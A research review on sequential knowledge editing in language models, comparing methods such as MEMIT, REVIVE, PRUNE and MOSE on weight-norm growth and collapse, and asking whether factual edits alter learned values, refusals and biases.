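| Score | Llama-3-8B, unedited | Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | Llama-3-8B, MEMIT with REVIVE | GPT-J, unedited | GPT-J, MEMIT | GPT-J, MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 7.0 | 62.3 | 95.6 | 15.2 | 54.0 | 97.6 |
| Paraphrase score | 9.4 | 55.0 | 84.6 | 17.7 | 52.7 | 87.8 |
| Neighborhood score | 89.7 | 48.1 | 62.2 | 83.5 | 53.6 | 66.5 |
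| Generation entropy | 635 | 522 | 603 | 622 | 594 | 616 |

Llama-3-8B kept an average of 86 percent of its performance on language tasks after 10,000 edits by methods with REVIVE. Its performance had fallen close to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and had collapsed after 8,000 with AlphaEdit alone. REVIVE also helped MEND, which doesn't use a closed-form formula. After MEND made 1,000 single edits from zsRE to GPT-J, the model answered none of the edited questions correctly without REVIVE and 81 percent with it.

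Related facts were protected much less well. The neighborhood score of 62.2 on Llama-3-8B is only slightly above the scores of about 60 that other researchers obtained by restraining the weight norm or the value vectors. In a separate test with 3,000 single edits, AlphaEdit scored 64.4 with or without REVIVE, while DeltaEdit, which reduces the alignment between the residuals of different edits, scored 78.7. Protecting the dominant directions therefore preserves general abilities, but reducing interference between edits protects related facts better.

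Protecting more directions by raising the threshold from 10 to 30 percent increased the neighborhood score on Llama-3-8B from 62.2 to 71.9 but lowered the paraphrase score from 84.6 to 67.6. This may be because an edit affects both rewordings of its own fact and facts about neighboring subjects through some of the same directions. Protecting more directions also removes more of each update, so weaker edits could explain both changes.

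### Less growth as a by-product

REVIVE does not penalize the weight norm, yet it greatly reduced the norm's growth in the one edited layer of GPT-J that the researchers tracked during 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Edits | Weight norm, MEMIT | Weight norm, MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

MEMIT increased the weight norm about 200-fold, but it increased the sum of the weights' absolute values less than sixfold. If every weight had grown by the same factor, both measures would have grown by that factor too, so most of the growth must be in a very small share of the weights.

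The REVIVE figures also suggest that a model can keep working after a large weight change in a suitable direction. If the total change is roughly perpendicular to the original matrix, a rise in norm from 105.5 to 163.5 implies a change with a norm of about 125, larger than that of the original weights. A random change of that size would typically move a layer's outputs by more than their original length. GPT-J still produced varied text and kept nearly all the edited facts. It might have kept working with that much random noise in one layer, but MEMIT edits six layers.

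However, REVIVE does not isolate the effect of direction, because removing components from an update also makes it shorter. In Llama-3-8B, the protected group contains at most about a tenth of the 4,096 output directions and 3 percent of the input directions, so a randomly oriented update would lose no more than about 7 percent of its norm. If real edits lose much more, they must point disproportionately toward the dominant directions.

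Even small reductions could add up, because larger weights lead to longer value vectors in later edits. REVIVE may also limit growth more directly. It recomputes the singular directions from the current weights before each update, so it would protect a direction that earlier edits had made dominant, and later edits could not enlarge that direction further.

### The condition number and matrix drift

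*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* attributes the loss of general abilities to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. It proves an upper limit on how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the key's original value vector, and this limit rises with the condition number.

The argument doesn't show that a high condition number harms a model, because the upper limit can rise while the actual distance stays small. More importantly, keys don't change to compensate for an edit. With the key fixed, the output changes by Δkⱼ, an expression that doesn't include the condition number.

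The measurements are more useful than the theorem. In Llama-2-7B, editing hardly changed the smallest singular value, so the condition number rose because the largest one rose. The table gives the largest singular value of the total weight change for each method.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 127.9 |
| 200 | 57.6 | 935 | 191.0 |

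If many edits change the weights in the same direction, this value grows in proportion to their number. For MEND, it grows ninefold between 10 and 100 edits, which is close to proportional. Over the same range, it only doubles for ROME and triples for MEMIT, so most of their edits don't reinforce one another. MEMIT's fortyfold increase over the next 100 edits is too large to come from alignment between edits of constant size. The individual changes must also have become much larger, as expected from the feedback between weights and value vectors.

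PRUNE, the remedy proposed in the paper, compresses any singular value of the total weight change that exceeds the largest singular value of the original matrix, but keeps the singular directions. In most of the experiments, the researchers applied it once, after the last edit. After 100 zsRE edits with MEMIT, Llama-2-7B's performance on general tasks fell almost to zero without PRUNE but stayed close to the unedited model's when PRUNE was applied.

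PRUNE can repair the model with a single correction after editing, which is evidence that much of the harm came from a few oversized components of the weight change. The model also kept the edited facts after the correction, so those components were not essential to them. But PRUNE shrinks some components more than others, which changes the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

The benefit did not last over longer sequences of edits. When Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B one fact at a time, PRUNE collapsed at 400 edits, the same point as MEMIT. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues prove that trimming updates after computing them leaves the worst-case rate of weight growth unchanged.

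*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* describes the damage as drift from the model's original semantic space. During sequential editing of GPT-2 XL on zsRE, ROME raised the sum of the absolute weights in the edited layer by 317 percent, and MEMIT raised it by 61 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27 percent.

The researchers then ran 200 prompts from the same task through GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B and plotted the outputs of the edited layer in two dimensions. A straight line could largely separate the edited model's outputs from the original's. As the researchers set more columns of the update matrix to zero, the two groups moved back together. They attribute this to the smaller norm, but zeroing columns also changes which inputs the update affects, because each column determines how the update responds to one entry of the key.

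The Editing Anchor Compression method keeps only the entries of the value vector that matter most for the new fact, sets the others to zero, and retrains the ones it kept with a penalty on their size. It preserved more than 70 percent of general abilities on both models, although performance still declined after many edits. In question-answering tests, removing the selection step did more harm than removing the size penalty. This is slight evidence that the direction of the change matters more than its size, but the selection step also shortens the vector.

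### Whether any experiment isolates size

Penalizing the distance from the original weights may look like a pure test of size, but it also changes the direction of each update. For a single fact with key k, the penalty used in ENCORE turns the row vector of the MEMIT update into a multiple of

kᵀ(λC + λₙI)⁻¹

As λₙ grows, the identity matrix outweighs the key covariance C, and the update turns toward k itself.

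The table shows the consequence for the two-entry example from the discussion of whitening, where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is (1, 1). It assumes λ = 1 and a residual of length 10.

| Penalty strength λₙ | Norm of the weight change | Movement of the edited output | Movement for the common key (1, 0) | Movement for the rare key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.98 | 5.02 | 0.050 | 4.98 |
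| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

A penalty of 10 makes the weight change six times smaller, but the common key moves about two-thirds further. The improvement Gupta and colleagues found with this penalty could therefore come from the smaller size, the new direction or both.

Liu and colleagues rescale the value vector, which comes closer to isolating size. This keeps the direction of the new value vector, but the weight change depends on the residual, which is the new vector minus the old one. Suppose the old vector is (5, 0) and the new one is (6, 8), so the residual is (1, 8). Rescaling the new vector to length 5 gives (3, 4) and a residual of (−2, 4), which is shorter but points 34 degrees away from the original residual.

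For a given key and covariance, however, rescaling leaves the input side of the update, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, unchanged, so each edit still affects the same keys in the same proportions. The much later collapse in these experiments must therefore come from shorter residuals, from residuals that point in a different direction, or from the effect of both on later edits, and not from less overlap between keys. Of the experiments described here, these give the strongest evidence that size contributes to collapse.

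Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, kept the size of the matrix exactly constant. Their method, MOSE, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the outputs without changing their lengths. Since RᵀR = I,

‖RW‖² = tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW) = ‖W‖²

The singular values and the condition number also stay the same. The method chooses R to bring the outputs for the edited keys as close as possible to their targets while moving other outputs as little as possible.

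After 4,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE had an edit success of 98.9 percent and a locality score of 89.7, compared with 90.2 and 78.3 for AlphaEdit. MEMIT scored zero on both. Xu and colleagues report that MOSE retained about 96 percent of general abilities. MOSE's orthogonal matrix can't lengthen any output, so edits evidently don't need longer value vectors to succeed. But MOSE also chooses a different layer for each fact and edits the two neighboring layers. In an ablation, using a fixed layer gave the weakest editing performance, so the gain over other methods doesn't come from the constant norm alone.

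A constant norm does not guarantee that the model still works, either. To illustrate the mathematics, Xu and colleagues also multiplied the weights by a series of random orthogonal matrices, and both the norm and the condition number stayed constant. But such a matrix would send the layer's output for every key in an arbitrary direction, and the information that later layers use from this layer would almost certainly be lost.

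### Controls of equal norm

No experiment described here rescales a sequentially edited matrix to its original norm and then tests the model, or compares real edits with random changes of equal norm. Researchers could do both with models they have already edited.

Altering only the total change, D = Wₙ − W₀, is a better test than rescaling the whole matrix. If editing has made the norm ten times larger, rescaling the matrix to its old norm also reduces the original weights, W₀, to a tenth of their strength, which could break the model by itself. In the table, Q is a random orthogonal matrix of the appropriate size.

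| Change added to W₀ | What stays the same | What differs from D |
|---|---|---|
| cD, with c between 0 and 1 | Direction | Size |
| QD | Size, and how far the output for each key moves | The directions in which outputs move |
| DQ | Size, and the available output directions | Which keys the change affects |
| Random matrix with the norm of D | Size | Which keys the change affects, and the directions in which outputs move |

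If the weight norm alone determined the harm, the last three changes would do as much damage as D. If D and QD were equally harmful but DQ did much less harm, the damage would depend on which keys the change reaches and how far it moves their outputs. That result would fit the normalization route, in which a long output weakens the rest of the stream whatever its direction. If QD did much less harm than D, the direction in which the edits push the outputs would matter too.

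These tests should use models at several stages before collapse. MEMIT eventually made the norm in GPT-J about 200 times larger, and a change that large would probably destroy the model in almost any direction. REVIVE needs its own control, in which researchers protect an equal number of randomly chosen directions and scale each update to match its norm under REVIVE. If the model still collapsed, REVIVE's benefit would come from the directions it protects rather than from smaller updates.

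## What each explanation implies about facts and values sharing storage

Most experiments on spillover measure lost facts or lost abilities, but edits could also change a model's learned values. Suppose that after some factual edits, a model refuses a request it used to grant or judges an action differently. This would be evidence that the model stores facts and values together only if overlapping keys caused the change. Growing weights or a disabling edit could cause the same change in a model that stored facts and values separately.

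### Three meanings of shared storage

In the weakest sense, facts and values share storage if both depend on the same weight matrix. Sharing a matrix means little by itself, because edits don't spread between perpendicular whitened keys in the same matrix.

Facts and values share storage in a stronger sense if they use overlapping directions within a matrix. An edit to a fact then also changes the matrix's output for some key in a prompt that engages a learned value, but this affects the value only if later layers respond to the change. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris adds a vector that makes "Paris" more probable, and this vector may not affect whether the model refuses a request.

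A model may also compute its judgments from factual beliefs. Suppose a model believes that grapes are poisonous to dogs and advises a user not to feed them to their dog. After an edit makes the model believe that grapes are harmless to dogs, it approves of feeding them. Its disposition to protect dogs hasn't changed, since it still warns against chocolate. The new advice follows from the edited fact, so it isn't spillover, and the advice would change even if the model stored facts and values in separate matrices.

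Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, built small artificial models that keep facts and values separate. One part reads descriptions of two workshops and extracts how many people each would help and whether the organizers have promised to run it. Another part gives each workshop a score of n + w, where n is the number of people and w is the weight of the promise, and picks the higher score. In one version, an ordinary promise has a weight of 2.5. A promised workshop for three people then scores 5.5, so it beats an unpromised workshop for five but loses to one for six. If the reading part mistakes the six for a five, the choice changes while the weight of the promise stays the same. Such errors occurred because the reading part sometimes confused a room number with the number of people.

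### What each explanation predicts

A ROME edit with key k and edit residual δ moves the output for another key k′ by p(k, k′)δ. Let r be a vector of length one in the direction that later layers use as a signal for some value, such as a reason to refuse. The signal at that token changes by

p(k, k′)(r·δ)

The signal changes only if both factors are nonzero. If p is 0.1 and the residual has length 10 and points exactly along r, the signal changes by 1. But the layer's output in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction typically has a cosine of only 1/64 with r, so a residual in a random direction would typically change the signal by about 0.016.

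The overlap explanation therefore predicts selective changes, with the largest for prompts whose keys lie close to the edited key, such as requests that mention the edited subject. The formula covers only the direct effect at one token, but attention can carry a change to later tokens.

If the growing-weights explanation is right and the edited layers overwhelm the rest of the model, refusals, moral judgments and arithmetic should all deteriorate, whatever the prompt is about. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for knowledge, in which sequential ROME edits to medical facts severely damaged a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's performance on both medical and non-medical subjects. If such a model also stopped refusing harmful requests, that would not be evidence that facts and values share storage.

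A disabling edit shows only that values depend on a working model. A model that repeats one word can neither refuse a request nor carry it out. It may appear safer on a test that counts harmful answers because it no longer gives any.

| Cause of the change | Values affected | Arithmetic and other abilities | Evidence that facts and values share storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Mainly those engaged by prompts with keys close to the edited key | Mostly intact | Yes |
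| Growing weights | Most or all | Decline as well | No |
| Disabling edit | All | Lost | No |
| Changed factual belief | Judgments that depend on the edited fact | Intact | No |

Broad damage can look selective if some behaviors are more fragile than others. Suppose a refusal wins over compliance by a margin of 1, while the right answer to a sum wins by 5. A disturbance of 2 to both could reverse the refusal and leave the sum unchanged. Random weight changes with the same norm as the edit can reveal this difference, because they would also reverse the refusal more easily than the sum.

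### Moral judgments and biases after edits

Editing methods can change moral judgments that are phrased as facts. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, edited GPT-2 XL's judgments of 300 specific actions under each of four ethical frameworks. One edit made the model complete "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" with "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability".

Nearly every ROME edit made the new judgment the model's top answer. The new judgment appeared for 79 percent of prompts with a reworded verb phrase, but for only 27 percent of prompts with a reworded action. With LoRA, the figures were 93 and 86 percent. Ripa and Davies suggest that models may store moral reasoning in a more distributed way than facts.

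A simpler explanation for ROME's results is that it reads the key at the last token of the action. Changing the verb after the action therefore leaves the key unchanged, while rewording the action changes it. *Keys to Robust Edits* found that ordinary factual edits also carry over poorly to reworded subjects. ROME's results therefore fit the overlap explanation but are not evidence that moral judgments are stored differently from facts.

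The edits also don't show that a learned value has changed. A model could complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" and still decline to help a student cheat. Ripa and Davies tested how edited models completed sentences, not what they would advise or refuse. Neighboring judgments hardly changed, but they measured this as the absolute difference in token probabilities, which is small whenever the probabilities themselves are small. They did not test general abilities.

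In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) looked for unintended changes in bias. They built a dataset of 3,516 edits to biographical facts, such as a person's gender, citizenship or field of work. In one experiment, they edited one of these properties in GPT-J and tested whether the model still got another property of the same person right.

| Edited property | Tested property | Accuracy before editing | After fine-tuning | After MEND | After MEMIT |
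|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 24% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Place of birth | Field of work | 22% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

Halevy and colleagues interpret these losses as signs of strong gender and nationality biases. But the overlap explanation predicts losses like MEMIT's even in an unbiased model, because all facts about one person share nearly the same key. Accuracy alone can't reveal a bias, which would show in the wrong answers, for instance if the model gave a physicist a stereotypically female occupation after an edit changed his gender.

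Across eight pairs of properties, MEMIT lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 16 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and only 1 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Training a model for conversation doesn't consistently protect it from this loss.

Another experiment tested facts about other people who already had the attribute that the edit inserted, grouping them by race, geographic origin and gender. For example, after an edit changed someone's native language from Dutch to English, the researchers asked about native speakers of English and checked whether the model had become less confident in "English". Positive overlap should make the model more confident, because it would push the answers for these people toward English too.

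Confidence did fall in some cases. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model most affected, it fell for 3 of the 8 combinations of gender and property and for a third of the 30 combinations of race and property. Either negative overlap or general damage could cause this, and the main experiments include no test of general abilities that would separate the two. Differences between groups could also reflect fragility. After MEND edits to citizenship, GPT-J lost confidence in the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from African and Asian countries, but less so for citizens of North American countries. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more training data about North America and represented those people more robustly.

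The clearest changes appeared in longer texts. After one MEMIT edit, GPT-J began a description of the physicist Arthur Schawlow by calling him "a female cat". Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that the model wrote before and after such edits. A positive average score meant that a flaw was more common after editing. Sexism averaged 0.51 after edits to gender, and xenophobia averaged 0.17 after edits to citizenship.

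Most of the gender edits changed men into women. If GPT-J already wrote about women in a more sexist way, such an edit could expose this bias without changing the weights that produce it. As with the grapes, the edit would change a factual belief but not a disposition. To test this, researchers could compare the descriptions with what the unedited model writes about real women in similar careers. Halevy and colleagues compared them only with earlier descriptions of the same people, so the increase in sexism doesn't show that the edits strengthened the model's bias. The description of Schawlow as a cat may simply result from damage to what the model knows about him.

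### Safety scores alongside general abilities

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested both safety and general abilities after sequential CounterFact edits. They conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. They used two safety tests, neither of which measures refusals: TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which a model classifies statements as hateful or harmless.

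The table compares these scores with MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. All scores are percentages.

| Model and method | Edits | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unedited | 0 | 45.2 | 61.3 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| With MEMIT | 20 | 47.0 | 64.1 | 30.0 | 50.2 |
| With MEMIT | 100 | 44.9 | 60.4 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, unedited | 0 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
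| With ROME | 20 | 53.1 | 65.2 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| With ROME | 50 | 41.2 | 46.4 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| With ROME | 100 | 18.8 | 0.3 | 28.3 | 52.5 |

The results for ROME are consistent with broad damage to the model. After 20 edits, Mistral-7B-Instruct had changed little. After 50, its TruthfulQA score had fallen sharply, but so had its scores on the general tests. After 100, it had lost nearly all its everyday reasoning ability, yet both safety scores had risen. Li and colleagues observed such increases with several methods and suspect that severe disruption of the model's knowledge causes them.

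The ToxiGen scores support this suspicion. Many of the broken models in the study score either 43.3 or 56.7 percent. These add up to 100, so the models probably give the same answer to every statement. The unedited Llama-2-7B base model scores 42.8 percent, about what it would get by always choosing one answer, so the test can hardly measure a loss of safety.

The losses from MEMIT look more selective. After 100 edits, Llama-2-7B-chat had lost 5.5 points on TruthfulQA but about 1 point or less on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole loss. But TruthfulQA tests what a model accepts as true, and CounterFact edits insert falsehoods. The edits may have disturbed other facts or made the model more likely to choose false answers in general. Neither effect would be evidence of a change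 in how the model treats people or what it refuses.

Some of the safety data may also contain an error. On Llama-2-7B, the safety scores for PMET and ROME are almost identical from 1 to 100 edits, even though by 100 edits ROME had reduced the model's MMLU score to nearly zero and PMET had left it unchanged.

More recent work isolates a change in a disposition more convincingly. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then gave the model passages that contradicted its answers and measured how strongly it preferred each remembered answer to the one in the passage. This preference normally varies in strength from fact to fact. After editing with cautiously tuned LoRA, its spread across unedited facts was 36 percent smaller, although the MMLU score had not changed. MEMIT produced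 the same pattern but also lowered MMLU from 62.8 to 60.5 percent.

Anand also tested how well the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, by letting the model skip the questions it was least confident about and plotting the error rate against the share it answered. A larger area under this curve means that confidence is a worse guide to which questions to skip. Editing increased the area by 0.107, while a random weight change of equal norm increased it by only 0.005 at the same MMLU score. The size of the weight change therefore can't explain the damage by itself.

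This is good evidence that factual edits can alter a disposition while leaving general knowledge largely intact. But the disposition concerns evidence rather than people or refusals, and the comparison doesn't show that overlapping keys caused the change. The edits may have taught the model to give new answers with unusual confidence, for example. Anand's results also show why a control for general abilities matters. Three of the five model-method combinations he tested fell to chance on MMLU, even though every edit succeeded and locality appeared normal.

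### Where refusal is represented

Refusal is the learned value that researchers have located most precisely. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that each chat model they studied had one direction in its residual stream that strongly controlled refusal. Changing the activations along this direction could make a model refuse less or more.

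*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for unclear requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. But steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper and excessive refusals. The researchers attribute this to a core of features common to all refusals, with other features that shape the style of each kind.

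*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two further corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that many directions can control refusal, and that these form cones rather than a single line. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. The model represents harm at the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful when it doesn't refuse.

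These directions are in the residual stream, but the overlap coefficient compares keys. Finding a refusal direction therefore doesn't show whether an edit will affect refusals. Researchers also need to know whether prompts the model refuses produce keys close to the edited key, and whether the edit residual points partly along the refusal direction.

In a chat model, the tokens between the user's instruction and the reply, where refusal is located, are usually the same in every conversation. The Wikipedia text used to compute ROME's key covariance doesn't contain these tokens, so ROME may protect their keys poorly. If an edited key overlapped with one of them, the edit could affect refusals on every subject. Overlap would then cause broad changes in refusal, contrary to its usual prediction, although arithmetic answers in the same chat format might change too.

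Copying weights between models gives more direct evidence about whether facts and refusals depend on the same matrices. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) used two pairs of models, each with one safety-trained member, and copied either the feed-forward or the attention weights from that model into its counterpart. The tests used 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The table shows how many requests the combined models refused.

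| Benchmark | Qwen-based pair: feed-forward weights | Qwen-based pair: attention weights | Llama-based pair: feed-forward weights | Llama-based pair: attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

Feed-forward weights transferred far more refusals than attention weights did in both pairs. This may be partly because Llama-3.1-8B has about four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. When Zong and colleagues copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 transferred the most refusals, and layer 8 stood out within that block.

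MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, which has the same layout as Llama-3.1-8B. Factual edits and refusals therefore probably depend on some of the same matrices, at least in layer 8. This is sharing only in the weakest sense, because Zong and colleagues copied every feed-forward matrix in a layer, whereas MEMIT changes only one, and they didn't compare directions within the matrices. The blocks also interacted. In five of the six searches, adding more safety-trained blocks reduced the number of refusals at some point.

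*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) did compare directions, but for weight changes from fine-tuning rather than editing. If safety had its own subspace, weight changes that affect safety should lie mostly inside it, and changes from unrelated training should lie mostly outside it. The researchers found no such subspace. Training on helpful and harmful material changed the weights along strongly overlapping directions, which they describe as a general learning subspace. This makes strict separation less plausible. But if every kind of training changes the weights along these directions, the overlap isn't evidence of a special connection between facts and values.

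Training can also make refusal and factual knowledge interact. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general abilities and correct answers, while teaching them second preserved both. Because the order mattered, the two kinds of training must affect each other, but this doesn't show that they use overlapping keys.

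### A test of shared directions

A direct test would measure the overlap between factual edits and value-laden prompts, then check whether this overlap predicts changes in the model's behavior. Researchers could begin with single edits to an instruction-tuned model, using the corrected version of ROME. For each edit, they would record the edited key k, the residual δ, and the edited layer's keys k₁, k₂, … at every token of the value-laden prompts.

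They would also need a score for each value, such as the log odds of refusing rather than complying. Let gₜ be the gradient of this score with respect to the edited layer's output at token t, meaning how much the score changes when that output moves slightly. The predicted effect of the edit on the score is then approximately

Σₜ p(k, kₜ)(gₜ·δ)

The gradient accounts for attention and the later layers, which the simpler formula with r leaves out. The prediction is reliable only for small changes, so researchers should test it first on edits scaled to a fraction of their normal strength.

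The prompts should include harmful requests, moral choices and descriptions of people from different groups. They should also include harmless requests with sensitive words. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that safety mechanisms can suppress accurate and useful answers to such requests. Arithmetic and unrelated factual questions would reveal general damage. Some prompts should use no words from the edited subject's name, so that shared spelling doesn't cause the overlap.

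If overlap causes the changes, the predicted effects should match the measured ones in size and direction. Random weight changes of equal norm should have less effect on the same prompts. If they change refusals just as much, the refusals are probably fragile. If refusals and arithmetic decline together only after many edits, regardless of the predicted effects, growing weights are a better explanation.

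As another control, researchers could put the original fact back into the prompt, for example by stating that grapes are poisonous to dogs. If the model then returns to its earlier advice, the edit probably changed the factual belief behind the advice rather than the value.

No one appears to have published results from this test. Halevy and colleagues cite a benchmark by Hazra and colleagues (2024) for the effects of editing on safety, but a change in safety scores alone doesn't show what caused it. Anand used random changes of equal norm but didn't measure learned values. Ji used them too, but tested the opposite direction, editing a value and checking whether the model retained the facts.

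One of Ji's experiments shows how easily such a test could mislead. Ji trained 12 small models to answer three questions about a pair of workshops: which one to choose, which one keeps a promise and which one helps more people. He then replaced the weights for the choice question with a copy of the weights for the question about helping more people. When keeping a promise conflicted with helping more people, the edited models always chose the workshop that helped more people, which the original models had never done. Random weight changes of equal norm produced this choice in only 0.3 percent of cases. The edited models still answered every factual question correctly.

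The edited models were only answering a factual question, which made it seem that they had acquired a new priority. Ji then scored the same answers by a rule that a promise should be broken only if the other workshop helps at least three more people. The edited models broke every promise the rule required them to keep. A test on language models would therefore need moral choices with both small and large differences between the options, so that a factual answer given instead of a moral judgment could not be mistaken for a changed value.
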